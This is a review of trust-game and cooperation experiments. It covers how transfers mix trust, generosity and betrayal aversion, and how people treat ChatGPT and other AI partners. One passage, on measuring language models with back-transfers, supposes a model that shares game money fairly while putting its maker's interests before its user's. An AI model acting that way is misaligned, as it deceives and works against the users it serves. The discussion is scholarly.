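The truster can expect to gain from trusting only if she thinks the chance that her partner will honour her trust is above a certain threshold. That threshold is the amount she loses if he betrays her, divided by the difference between her honoured and betrayed payoffs. In one experiment, she received $10 if she played safe, $15 if he honoured her trust and $8 if he betrayed it, so the threshold was 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

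Trusting can require a much higher share of honourable trustees to pay off. In a game that EconPort's *Dictator Controls for Trust Game* describes, trustors received $5 if they played safe, $7.50 if their trust was honoured and nothing if it was betrayed, so trusting paid only if at least two thirds of trustees were honourable. Seventeen of 30 trustors took the risk, but only four of their trustees honoured it. Those 17 trustors earned an average of about $1.76 each, compared with the $5 they would have received by playing safe.

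This version makes it easy to say what a trustor must believe if she cares only about money, but it reveals less about her, because someone who is 70 per cent sure of her partner makes the same choice as someone who is 99 per cent sure.

### What a transfer mixes together

Trustors care about more than money, so their transfers are hard to interpret. *Decomposing Trust*, by Engelmann, Friedrichsen and colleagues, lists four influences that earlier research had identified: beliefs about whether the trustee will reciprocate, preferences about how much each player ends up with, attitudes to risk, and betrayal aversion. *Betrayal aversion* means being more reluctant to take a chance on another person than to take the same chance on a lottery.

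Two people might both send $5 for different reasons. One expects to get half of the $15 back. The other expects nothing, but is happy to spend $5 so that a stranger can have $15. A third person might be as optimistic as the first and still send nothing, because she dislikes gambling. A fourth might enjoy a lottery but send nothing because she hates the thought of someone cheating her. Only the first two would score as trusting, although the second has no confidence in her partner.

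Researchers who mainly want to know what people expect of a trustee may do better to ask them, as *On the Economics and Biology of Trust* recommends after analysing both surveys and games. It found that attitudes to risk and betrayal influenced general survey answers about trust as much as they influenced transfers, but did not affect people's beliefs about how trustworthy others were. A precise question such as "How much do you think he will return?" can therefore isolate an expectation, whereas a transfer also reflects attitudes to risk and betrayal.

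The game also doesn't test knowledge of tenancy law, which is most of what the tenant in the earlier example needs from her chatbot. Returning money takes no such knowledge, so someone willing to send a chatbot $10 might still be unwise to take its legal advice. The transfer is therefore closer to a measure of moral trust than of performance trust.

### Removing the chance of a return

In a 2004 experiment, summarised in EconPort's *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, the economist James Cox estimated how much of a transfer comes from generosity rather than trust. He compared the ordinary trust game with two others. In one, the trustor could send money as usual but the trustee could not return any, so nobody who understood the rules could have sent money in the hope of getting it back. If people send an average of $6 in the ordinary game and $4 in this one, Cox's method attributes $4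 to generosity and $2 to trust.

Cox's other comparison tested why trustees return money. In this version, the trustors made no decision. Cox gave the trustees the same sums that trustees in the ordinary game had received, and gave the trustors what the original trustors had kept. The trustees could then give some of their money to the trustors. These trustees had no favour to repay, so if trustees in the ordinary game returned more, the difference would reflect *reciprocity*, a wish to repay kindness with kindness.

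Generosity mattered a lot. In the ordinary game, 26 of 32 trustors sent money, but so did 19 of 30 who knew they would get nothing back. Trustors in the ordinary game sent enough more for Cox to conclude that trust also played a part. Figures in EconPort's *Dictator Controls for Investment Game* imply that 18 of 32 trustees returned money in the ordinary game, compared with 13 of 32 when they had no favour to repay. Cox analysed the amounts and also found evidence of reciprocity.

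An earlier draft with different data, *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity* (Cox, 2000), did not show the result for trustors. Average transfers were $6.00 in the ordinary game and $5.81 when trustees could return nothing, a difference that chance could easily explain. But two later experiments with online participants support the published finding. *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects* (Mayo, McCabe and Krueger, 2020) and *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) both found that people sent more when the trustee could return something.

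Neither of these experiments reproduced the result for reciprocity. In Drucker and colleagues' version, trustees gave back about as much when the money was sent automatically as when their partners chose to send it. A trustee who has $28 while his partner has $4 may want to reduce the gap, however it arose. Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2015), in *Trust and reciprocity*, did find reciprocity after accounting for inequality between the players, so it remains unclear whether trustees reciprocate trust. A back-transfer may show that a trustee is fair-minded without showing that he responds to trust.

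Brülhart and Usunier (2012), in *Does the trust game measure trust?*, tested for generosity in another way. They gave some trustees in Lausanne nothing to start with and others 10 or 20 Swiss francs, and told the trustors how much their trustees had. Trustors acting out of generosity alone should have sent more to the poorer trustees. Across 169 pairings, trustors sent an average of 7 of their 10 francs, and the trustee's wealth made almost no difference. Brülhart and Usunier conclude that altruism is not the trustors' main motive.

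This seems to conflict with Cox's finding that nearly two thirds of people sent money when none could come back. Both results could be right if some trustors like turning $1 of their own into $3 for somebody else, whether that person is rich or poor. Some may also have wanted to help a poor trustee but expected him to keep more of the money, so the two effects cancelled out. Brülhart and Usunier's test is therefore better at ruling out charity towards the poor than generosity in general. Cox's subtraction accounts for both, but different people played each of his games, so it gives a group average and cannot identify which individuals were trusting.

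### Asking for a minimum probability

Cox's method does not separate a fear of betrayal from a dislike of risk. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, tried to do so using the two-choice game with payoffs of $10, $15 and $8. They asked participants how likely the good outcome would have to be before they would give up the safe $10, and called this the *minimum acceptable probability*.

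Participants had good reason to answer honestly. If the minimum probability a participant stated was no higher than the true probability, she took the gamble, and otherwise she got $10. Her answer could not change the true probability, so exaggerating could only hurt her. For example, if she would accept a 40 per cent chance but demanded 60 per cent, and the true probability was 50 per cent, she would get the $10 even though she preferred the gamble.

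The experiment had three versions, with different participants in each. In the trust game, another person decided the outcome, and the true probability was the share of trustees in that session who had chosen to honour trust (29 per cent overall). In the second version, Bohnet and Zeckhauser drew a marble from a bowl with 29 white marbles and 71 black ones. Another participant received whatever a trustee would have earned but made no decision. The third version used the same bowl without a second participant.

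On average, participants demanded a probability of 0.37 when they gambled alone and 0.32 when the marble also determined another person's earnings, a difference that was not significant. When a person decided instead of the marble, participants demanded 0.54. Both players' payoffs were the same as in the second version, so neither generosity nor ordinary risk aversion can easily explain the increase. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute it to betrayal aversion.

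The formula for the two-choice game gives a rough idea of how much betrayal would have to hurt. If the averages came from one person who valued each dollar equally, she would have to feel about $3.50 worse about losing to an untrustworthy person than about losing to a black marble. This is large compared with the loss itself, which was $2.

The results could also arise because people dislike giving up control to someone else, find it tiring to judge a stranger, or feel uncomfortable owing a gain to another person's kindness. Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge that they cannot distinguish these explanations from betrayal aversion with their data, but they note that employers in other experiments paid to punish workers who shirked, which looks more like resentment of betrayal. Their samples were also small, with 25 to 31 decision-makers in each version. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, in *Betrayal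 Aversion*, later found the same general pattern in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States.

*Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* reports the opposite result from a larger pair of laboratory experiments, with 841 participants. The experiments matched the perceived chances of winning in a trust game and a lottery, and people were more willing to risk money on a person than on the lottery. The proposed explanation is that people feel uneasy showing a stranger that they distrust him. This might partly explain why the results conflict, since naming a minimum probability may feel less rude than turning someone down. It is plausible that betrayal aversion influences transfers, but this has not yet been established.

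### Three related games

Researchers also study cooperation with three other games, each of which involves trust less directly.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. A player may therefore defect out of greed even if she is sure her partner will cooperate.

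The *ultimatum game* measures fairness more than trust. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the division or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. *Reciprocal Motives* explains that people may reject an offer because they dislike unequal outcomes or because they want to punish an unkind proposal.

In the *stag hunt*, each player chooses between a small, certain payoff and a larger one that she gets only if both players choose it. Neither player gains by letting the other down, so each mainly has to judge whether the other will choose the larger payoff too.

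### Putting a machine in the trustee's place

A researcher can replace the human trustee with a chatbot or a robot and keep the rules the same. People may then send more or less money for reasons that have little to do with trust.

If a machine's earnings return to the research budget, a generous trustor has less reason to send anything, because her $5 no longer makes $15 for someone else. People may therefore send less to a machine even if they trust it as much as a person. Suppose they send an average of $6 to a person and $4 to a machine, but when the partner can return nothing, they send $3 to a person and $1 to a machine. By Cox's method, trust accounts for $3 of the transfer in both cases, and the $2 difference is generosity. Researchers can check for this by running the no-return game with both kinds of partner. They could instead pay the machine's earnings to a real person, but then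 trustors may be thinking about that person when they decide how much to send.

Someone also has to choose how much the machine returns. If the researcher writes the rule, a trustor who sends money is partly betting on the researcher's generosity. This is similar to Lee and See's idea of purpose, in which trust in automation is directed towards its designers. Alternatively, the program can copy decisions that human trustees made earlier, so that it offers the same expected return as a person. The program then resembles Bohnet and Zeckhauser's bowl of marbles, and people may treat it as one. *How to explain risky choices in trust games* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011) describes an experiment in which people's attitudes to risk predicted how much they bet on a computer's responses, but not how much they sent to a person.

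Researchers could use the bowl to test whether people see machines as trustees or as tools. They could ask participants for their minimum acceptable probability when a person, a robot or a marble decides the outcome. Participants who demanded about the same probability for the robot as for the marble would seem to regard the robot as a device, while those who demanded as much as they did for the person might fear that it would betray them. The test would work only if participants demanded different probabilities for the person and the marble, and the larger studies of betrayal aversion cast doubt on whether they do.

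Participants' knowledge of the machine matters as much as how it works. If they know only that their partner is "an AI", some may expect it to keep all the money, while others may assume that a university would not build a program that takes money from its students. Their transfers will reflect these guesses. Telling participants exactly how often the machine returns money removes the guesswork, but also the expectations the researcher may have wanted to study. Asking for minimum acceptable probabilities helps, because participants can say what odds they would accept without knowing or guessing the real ones. They also need to believe that nobody will change the odds afterwards, so Bohnet and Zeckhauser sealed the true probability for the marble draws in an envelope and taped it to the blackboard where everyone could see it.

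The back-transfer is harder to interpret as trustworthiness when the trustee is a machine. A person who returns $9 gives up $9 that he could have spent. Everett and colleagues point out that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do, so a machine may give up nothing. Bohnet and Zeckhauser describe a measure of the temptation to betray, which divides the trustee's gain from betrayal by the difference between the two players' payoffs after it. In their game, a trustee earned $22 by betraying and $15 by honouring trust, while the betrayed trustor got $8, so his temptation was 7/14, or 0.5. The calculation would give the same number for a chatbot, but that would not mean the chatbot was tempted. The trustor still risks her own money, so her transfer can be trusting behaviour.

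Yan and colleagues take a more favourable view of using back-transfers, the money returned in the game, to measure language models' trustworthiness. They argue that people usually delegate tasks to a model, which then decides how far to repay their trust, and that its choices in the game directly reveal its trustworthiness. This is reasonable if trustworthiness means good conduct, since a model can behave well without sacrificing anything. But a model might share imaginary dollars fairly because its training data includes many examples of people doing so, and still put its maker's interests before its user's. For the game to be evidence about such cases, researchers would need to show that models which return more money also treat their users better in other tasks.

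## Games with a human or a machine partner

People often cooperate less with a machine than with another person in economic games. There are two main explanations, and only the first is a lack of trust. People may expect less of machines, so someone who thinks a chatbot will keep her money doesn't send it any. Or they may feel they owe machines less, so someone who is sure a chatbot will share fairly still sees nothing wrong with taking all she can from it.

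Some decisions in these games don't depend on what a player expects the partner to do. For example, the trustee decides after receiving the tripled money, so low expectations of the trustor cannot explain why he keeps it.

### When ChatGPT decides for somebody else

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest of these experiments, with 3,552 people in Britain. Of these, 2,905 played five games for money, and the other 647 tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from people's. In each pair of players, ChatGPT could decide for one player, but that player still received the earnings, so a partner's generosity always benefited a real person.

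Four of the games were the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, the ultimatum game and a simple trust game. In the trust game, the trustor had 5 units of money and could send 2 of them, which the experimenters tripled. In the fifth game, both players picked one of five planets and earned more if they picked the same one.

In some versions of the experiment, chance determined whether ChatGPT took over, while in others players could choose to delegate to it. About two thirds of participants gave two answers for each game, one for a partner who decided for herself and one for a partner whose decision ChatGPT made.

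| Decision | Towards a human | Towards ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Sent money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Average back-transfer, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Average offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Smallest offer they would accept | 4.12 | 4.17 |

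All of these differences are statistically significant, although the last is tiny. Participants who had used ChatGPT before showed much the same gap. The gap also persisted when ChatGPT tried to imitate the other player based on her answers to seven personality questions.

Trusting ChatGPT less was reasonable in the trust game but a mistake in the stag hunt. As a trustee, it returned little. In the stag hunt it always cooperated, so participants who played safe earned 5 units instead of 8. They received no feedback between games, so they could not have learned this difference. Their lower trust therefore looks like general scepticism.

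The remaining participants gave a single answer without knowing whether a person or ChatGPT would decide for their partner. They behaved much as others did towards people, even though they expected many players to delegate to ChatGPT. The design may partly explain this. Participants who answered for both kinds of partner could see what the experimenters were comparing, as could the students who rated every version of the medical chatbot. Assigning each participant only one kind of partner would avoid this problem.

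### Exploiting a cooperative machine

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Each participant played one game once, with either a person or an AI, so the comparisons were between separate groups. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role. In the first four experiments, participants learned that its developers wanted it to reason much as humans do.

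In the trust game, both players got 30 points if the trustor played safe. If she trusted her partner, he could honour her trust, which gave them 70 points each, or betray it, which gave him 100 and her nothing. Each point was worth two cents.

Participants acting as trustors trusted the AI about as often as they trusted a person (78 and 74 per cent). Similarly, 55 per cent expected the AI to honour their trust and 56 per cent expected a person to. But when participants were the trustees, and knew that their partner had already taken the risk, 75 per cent honoured a person's trust and only 34 per cent honoured the AI's.

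Karpus and colleagues also used the game Chicken, in which players choose at the same time. They get 70 points each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 100 and her partner gets 20. Someone who expects her partner to defect should therefore cooperate, because 20 points are better than none. People cooperated less with the AI than with a person, at 56 per cent compared with 69. If they had expected the AI to be less cooperative than a person, they should have cooperated with it more.

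Participants also cooperated less with the AI in the prisoner's dilemma, at 36 per cent compared with 49 per cent with a person. Among those who predicted that their partner would cooperate, 71 per cent cooperated with a person and 54 per cent with the AI, so pessimism about the partner could explain at most part of the gap.

The results for Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma are less certain than the result for trustees. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. With the more common two-sided tests, the overall gap in each game would just miss the conventional threshold for significance.

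The stag hunt provided a way to check whether participants defected because they wanted to beat a machine, even if they earned fewer points themselves. A player who defected against a cooperative partner earned 50 points and left the partner with none, but she would have earned 100 by cooperating. If people mainly wanted to beat the AI, many should have defected. However, 80 per cent cooperated with the AI and 86 per cent with a person, and the difference was not significant.

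People can trust a partner in the hope of gaining from it themselves, so the partner may not feel that they have received a favour. For the last experiment, Karpus and colleagues designed a game in which the partner's move was plainly kind. The participant first took a risk by trusting her partner. The partner could then end the game safely or, for no extra gain, let her decide the outcome. If he let her decide, she could split $2 equally with him or keep it all. Among participants who reached this decision, 21 of 49 shared with a person (43 per cent) and 11 of 51 shared with the AI (22 per cent). Those who kept everything felt less guilty if their partner was an AI.

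### A smaller gap in Japan

Karpus and colleagues recruited through an American labour market, and people elsewhere may treat machines differently. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the same trust game and prisoner's dilemma, and compared them with 604 US participants from the earlier experiments.

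Japanese trustees honoured a person's trust 66 per cent of the time and an AI's 56 per cent of the time. The drop was much larger among American trustees, from 75 to 34 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated almost equally often with people (41 per cent) and with the AI (42 per cent).

Karpus and colleagues go too far in concluding that people in Japan do not exploit machines. Across both games, Japanese participants who had a cooperative partner, or expected one, cooperated with 69 per cent of people and 61 per cent of AIs. A study like this one had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of that size. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, but it comes mainly from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, the difference between the countries could have been due to chance.

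Guilt may help explain the contrast. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who exploited a cooperative partner reported average guilt of 1.5 if the partner was a person and 0.7 if it was an AI. Japanese participants felt similarly guilty in both cases, averaging 2.5 after exploiting an AI. However, participants rated their guilt only after the game, so the ratings cannot show that expecting to feel guilty stopped anyone from exploiting the AI.

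Japanese trustees were, if anything, less optimistic about the AI than American trustees, with 70 per cent predicting that it would cooperate, compared with 83 per cent. Yet they treated it better than the Americans did, which is hard to explain if people exploit machines because they distrust them.

### Expecting less or owing less

The two explanations make different predictions for most of these games. The table compares these predictions with the results of games played with the AI that copied human choices and with ChatGPT.

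| Decision | If people expect less of machines | If people owe machines less | Result with the AI that copied people | Result with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting, as trustor | Less often | About as often | About as often | Less often |
| Returning money, as trustee | No change | Less | Much less often | Slightly less |
| Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma | Less often | Less often | Less often | Less often |
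| Cooperating in Chicken | More often | Less often | Less often | Not played |
| Cooperating in the stag hunt | Less often | About as often | No significant change | Slightly less often |

The results with the AI that copied people fit the second explanation almost perfectly. With ChatGPT, both explanations seem to apply. Low expectations can explain why trustors and stag hunters held back, but not why trustees returned less.

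Participants' answers to Dvorak and colleagues' questionnaire also suggest a mixture. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated people 2.25 and the AI 2.08 for being trustworthy and cooperative. They rated their own concern for equality 3.26 when a person made the other player's decision and 2.99 when the AI did.

Neither explanation fits the planet game, because nobody can exploit a partner by naming a planet and a partner has no reason to be unkind. Participants may have found it harder to guess which planet ChatGPT would pick, and it rarely picked the popular one. Unpredictability can therefore reduce coordination even when people neither suspect a machine's motives nor want to exploit it.

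People seem to expect fairness from machines, even though they don't always treat machines fairly themselves. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, a news article by Dolan (2026), reports experiments in which more than 6,000 people could give up some of their own money to punish an unfair partner. They punished machines as often as they punished humans. In the ultimatum game, the smallest offers that participants would accept from ChatGPT were likewise no lower than those they would accept from people.

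### Who receives the machine's money

People might treat a machine worse than a person because nobody suffers when it loses. If so, they should treat it better when its earnings go to a person. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis tested this in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*. They had found that more than 160 studies of cooperation with machines differed widely in how they handled the machine's earnings and in what they told participants about them.

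In one experiment with 1,198 people, participants cared substantially more about a machine partner's payoff, and reciprocated more, when they knew that a person would receive the money. Participants who were told nothing about the earnings showed little concern for the machine. A follow-up study with 150 people suggested that participants in this position assumed nobody would receive the money because it suited them to believe so.

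This could explain why trustees were so much harsher in one study than in the other. They cut their average back-transfer by only about 8 per cent when their partner was ChatGPT, which was playing for a real person. The share who honoured trust fell by more than half when the partner was the AI that copied people, and those participants had no reason to think that anyone would lose money. The comparison is only suggestive, because the games and the participants also differed. In later experiments, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for an institution, but trustees still exploited it, perhaps because an institution is too remote to arouse much sympathy.

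Another possibility is that people feel they owe a machine nothing because it gave up nothing to help them. The ChatGPT experiment helps to separate this from the idea that nobody suffers if they keep the money. When ChatGPT decided to trust, the money belonged to a real person who had not made the decision. Trustees still returned nearly as much as usual, so whether someone had done them a favour seems to have mattered less than whether a person would get the money. This agrees with Drucker, Horn and colleagues' finding that trustees gave back about as much when the money was sent automatically.

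People may still exploit a machine that plays on behalf of a human. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) ran a laboratory experiment at Universitat Jaume I in Spain in which an artificial agent played the prisoner's dilemma for a human. When the game lasted one round, participants were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a person. When pairs played several rounds, participants cooperated less with the agent than with a person. More of them also defected against the agent while predicting that it would cooperate, a clear sign of exploitation.

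If a human beneficiary restores people's sense of obligation, we would expect the one-round result but not the result over several rounds. Repeated games give players other reasons to cooperate, such as keeping a partner's goodwill for the next round, and participants may have thought they could take more from an agent before it retaliated. Their behaviour would then reflect a judgement about the agent's strategy as well as a lack of obligation.

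### Why the studies disagree about expectations

The evidence that people expect less of machines is much less consistent, though some of the results differ less than they seem to. In the stag hunt, cooperation fell by six percentage points both with ChatGPT and with the AI that copied people. Only the ChatGPT result was significant, largely because that experiment had nearly 2,000 people who each answered for both a human partner and ChatGPT, while the other had about 100 people with each partner.

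Sampling error is unlikely to explain the disagreement about trustors. Trust was 12 points lower towards ChatGPT than towards people, but slightly higher towards the AI that copied people. Given the sample sizes, the second result is compatible with anything from about 9 points less trust in the AI to about 15 points more, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 12.

The two machines differed, and so did their descriptions. An AI "being developed to reason similarly to humans" sounds like a partner that would act as people do. Dvorak and colleagues used the version of ChatGPT from 30 January 2023 and showed participants examples of its output on unrelated tasks, which told them little about whether it would share money. But the description cannot be the full explanation, because some of Karpus and colleagues' later participants heard nothing about how the AI reasoned and still did not expect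 it to cooperate less than a person. Smaller details can also matter. Bazazi et al. (2025) report in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* that a gender label changes how people play.

The studies also measured expectations differently. Karpus and colleagues asked participants to predict what their partner would do, while Dvorak and colleagues inferred expectations from decisions and from general ratings of how trustworthy AI is. Someone might think AI less trustworthy in general and still expect a particular program to cooperate in a particular game. Asking for predictions in the ChatGPT experiment, from people who had only one kind of partner, would test expectations directly.

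Expectations also depend on what the machine has to do. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) uses a three-player guessing contest. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. If everybody guessed at random, the average would be about 50 and the best guess about 33. If everybody then guessed 33, the best guess would be about 22, and repeating this reasoning leads down to zero. A low guess therefore suggests that a player expects the others to reason well.

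In April 2024, 72 students played this contest against other students and then against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the language models. The average fell mainly because students who were good at strategic reasoning switched to zero. These students said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate. Players who tie share the prize, so a student may have hoped that all three players would choose zero.

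Every student played against people first, so some may have guessed lower the second time because they had thought about the problem for longer. The reasons they gave make it unlikely that this explains the whole effect. But the students overestimated the models, since ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both guessed 50. Any student who guessed below 50 beat them, so overestimating the models did not make students lose.

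More recent evidence also suggests that people do not always start out pessimistic. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2 and could chat with it. At first they cooperated about as much as pairs of people had in an earlier experiment, although the two experiments may not be directly comparable. Chatting may have helped, because people could ask the model what it intended to do.

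People may cooperate less with machines because they feel they owe them less or because they expect less from them. Together, these studies support the first explanation more strongly. Some participants exploited the machine even when they predicted that it would cooperate, and even when they knew that it had already trusted them. Expectations varied with the machine, its description and the task. A researcher who finds less cooperation with a machine should therefore ask participants what they expected before reporting less trust.

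### Promises written by ChatGPT

A person can also make her own decisions but let a machine communicate for her. In *Trust in times of AI*, Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023) studied this with 1,082 people in a trust game. If the trustor stayed out, both players got £1.25. If she trusted the trustee, he could keep £3.50 and leave her nothing, or take £2.50 and roll a die that gave her £3 unless it landed on one. Rolling was worth £2.50 to her on average, so trusting paid if more than half of trustees rolled.

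In one group, trustees could not send a message. In another, they could write one before the trustor decided. In the third, they could write a message or pick one of five promises written by ChatGPT. Trustors in this group knew that such promises were available but not whether the message they received was one of them.

| Group | Trustors who trusted | Trustees who rolled | Average return from trusting |
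|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 42% | 46% | £1.14 |
| Own messages | 56% | 66% | £1.66 |
| Own messages or ChatGPT's promises | 51% | 76% | £1.89 |

Trustees were most trustworthy when they could use ChatGPT's promises, but the share of trustors who trusted them, 51 per cent, was not significantly different from the share in either of the other groups. Almost half of trustors stayed out, although those who trusted earned 64p more on average.

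Trustees kept 79 per cent of their promises in the group that could only write their own and 78 per cent in the group with ChatGPT's help. However, the share who promised to roll rose from 56 to 82 per cent with ChatGPT's help, presumably because picking a ready-made promise takes no effort. Bogliacino and colleagues had predicted that less trustworthy people would be the ones to use ChatGPT for their promises, but found no sign of this.

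Trustors seem to have trusted promises slightly less when ChatGPT could write them. In the group with only human messages, 62 per cent of those who received a promise trusted their partner, compared with 57 per cent in the group where ChatGPT was available. In the ChatGPT group, promises that trustees had written themselves earned no more trust than ChatGPT's. Sending no message also looked worse in this group, where only 9 of the 32 trustors who received none trusted their partner. This may be because a partner who would not even click on a promise seemed to have something to hide.

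### What this means for disclosure

If people treat machines worse when they recognise them, rules that require disclosure may have a drawback. Dvorak and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires transparency about content that generative AI produces. They argue that transparency alone is not enough and that governments should also build public trust, for instance through rigorous independent testing. Karpus and colleagues cite earlier research on repeated games in which algorithms could get people to cooperate while people thought they were playing with a human, but cooperation collapsed once people knew their partner was a machine.

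Without disclosure, people would often be unable to tell whether ChatGPT or a person had made a decision. The 647 judges in the ChatGPT experiment generally could not distinguish the two. They did better than chance in most games when they also saw written reasons for the decisions, because ChatGPT's reasons were more technical. Players delegated slightly more often when their partners would not find out (41 per cent of decisions compared with 38).

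The cost of disclosure is less clear than these findings suggest. In an earlier version of the study, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), Dvorak and colleagues calculated that expected payoffs would be 6 per cent lower if both players acted as they do towards AI. This calculation left out ChatGPT's decisions. The published version includes them and compares the results with games in which no AI took part. Average expected payoffs rose in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the ultimatum game, because ChatGPT was more cooperative or generous than people were. They fell in the planet game. In the trust game, trustees gained. Trustors lost if ChatGPT took over at random, but not if players chose whether to delegate.

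Disclosure can also protect people. ChatGPT was a poor trustee, and a trustor who knew it was deciding could keep her money. If she didn't know, she would probably treat it as a person and lose money more often. A rule that raised cooperation by hiding the machine's role would work partly by preventing her from making an informed choice to keep her money.

Keeping the use of AI secret may not preserve cooperation. In Kube (2026), *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, participants played two group games without access to AI. In one, they could contribute to a common fund, and in the other, the group's result depended on whoever made the least effort. Participants contributed less and made less effort when they merely knew that other members might consult AI. They also felt more distant from those members and expected less of them.

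This seems to contradict the ChatGPT experiment, in which people treated an unknown partner like a human. Kube's participants could not use AI themselves, so they may have resented those who could or felt at a disadvantage, whereas everyone in the ChatGPT experiment had a turn with AI support. In that experiment, people also responded less to human-written promises once ChatGPT could write promises too, which also hints that suspicion of machines can spread to humans. Karpus and colleagues similarly warn that if people can never be sure whether they are dealing with a machine, they may start to exploit one another as they exploit machines.

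These experiments also differ from labelling AI-generated content because participants learned whether a person or a machine had made a decision about money, not whether a machine had written an advertisement or a letter. A tenant who learns that a chatbot wrote her landlord's email might trust its promises less, but she still knows that the landlord has her deposit and has no new reason to think that treating him unfairly would harm nobody. Most of the games also lasted a single round and involved a few pounds or dollars, so they cannot show how people would respond to such labels once they were used to them.

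## Games that vary an agent's appearance, name or manner

Comparing a machine with a person shows whether people treat the two differently, but not whether they would trust a more human-like machine more. To test that, researchers keep the machine as the partner and change its face, name or way of talking. Studies that ask people to rate human-like agents have had mixed results. The average effect across many studies of robots is positive, but some large experiments found no clear effect. In a game played for money, participants must also decide whether to risk any of it on an agent they find charming.

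### Four versions of the same chatbot

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) first studied what makes a chatbot seem human. They asked 1,100 people in ten countries to chat for about four minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and then describe anything that had made it seem human or not. About a third mentioned the flow of the conversation, and just under a quarter mentioned how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5 per cent brought up consciousness, although 75 per cent rated the chatbot as conscious when a questionnaire asked. The researchers therefore based the cues they tested mainly on how a chatbot converses.

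In the main experiment, 2,400 people had a live conversation with one of four versions of GPT-4o. There were 400 participants each from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States, and all of them knew they were talking to an AI. The four versions combined high or low levels of two sets of cues:

- *Design characteristics* covered presentation. At the high level, the chatbot had a human emoji and a name (Alex, or a local equivalent), wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. At the low level, it had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a neutral tone.
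- *Conversational sociability* covered how it related to the user. At the high level, it expressed warmth and empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. At the low level, it kept mainly to facts and the task.

As intended, people rated the version with both sets of cues more human-like than the version with neither, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. Each set alone raised the rating by about half as much (0.20 and 0.18 points).

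Participants then played a trust game with the chatbot. They had 100 points, which they could exchange for money or send to the chatbot, and the chatbot decided how much to return. Average transfers to the most and least human-like versions were almost identical (t = 0.04, p = 0.97). Reported trust did not rise significantly across the whole sample either.

A non-significant result can mean that the sample was too small, so Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference of a chosen size. They ruled out even a small difference in transfers (d = 0.20). With about 600 people per version, even a true difference of 0.12 between the two extremes would be hard to reconcile with the result.

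Participants did respond to the cues. Those who met the most human-like version sent it more messages than those who met the least human-like one (d = 0.25), perhaps partly because a chatbot that asks follow-up questions invites replies.

The experiment is better evidence about these particular cues than about perceived anthropomorphism. As with the investment adviser, the cues made the chatbot seem only slightly more human-like, by about a third of a standard deviation, so any resulting rise in transfers could have been too small to detect. Designers still have little reason to expect that an emoji and a name will make users more trusting, because their total effect was tiny at best.

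### Explaining the missing effect

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out that the cues did not change how competent or intelligent the chatbot seemed, or how far participants thought it shared their goals. They suggest that human-likeness increases trust only when people also think the agent is competent and shares their goals.

This makes sense for advice, because the tenant has no reason to think that a chatbot called Alex knows more about deposits than one with a robot emoji. It is less convincing for the trust game, which depends more on moral trust than on performance trust. There, a more convincing explanation is that the view of the chatbot's goals did not change. But the experiment did not vary competence or goals, so it could not test whether human-likeness would have helped in combination with them.

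The instructions may have mattered more. Before the game, the researchers told participants that the AI was motivated to maximise its own points, which a trustee does by returning nothing. Participants rated the most human-like version as warmer, but anyone who believed the instructions had good reason to disregard its warmth when deciding how much to send. Users of ordinary chatbots rarely get such a plain statement of the system's goal, so a friendly manner might influence them more.

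The conversations were also small talk on everyday subjects such as food, which reveals little about whether a partner will share money. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues chose these subjects because they are common and harmless, and they acknowledge that cues might affect people differently when they are seeking medical advice, financial guidance or comfort in a crisis. A voice or a body might also have more influence than text. Since GPT-4o is sociable by default, even the most machine-like version may have seemed fairly human.

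### Differences between countries

The average across six countries could conceal opposite effects in different countries. Brazilian participants reported more trust in the more human-like chatbot, and were also more willing to use it again and more likely to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with human-like design characteristics but low sociability reduced reported trust, willingness to use the chatbot again and the sense that it could be a friend.

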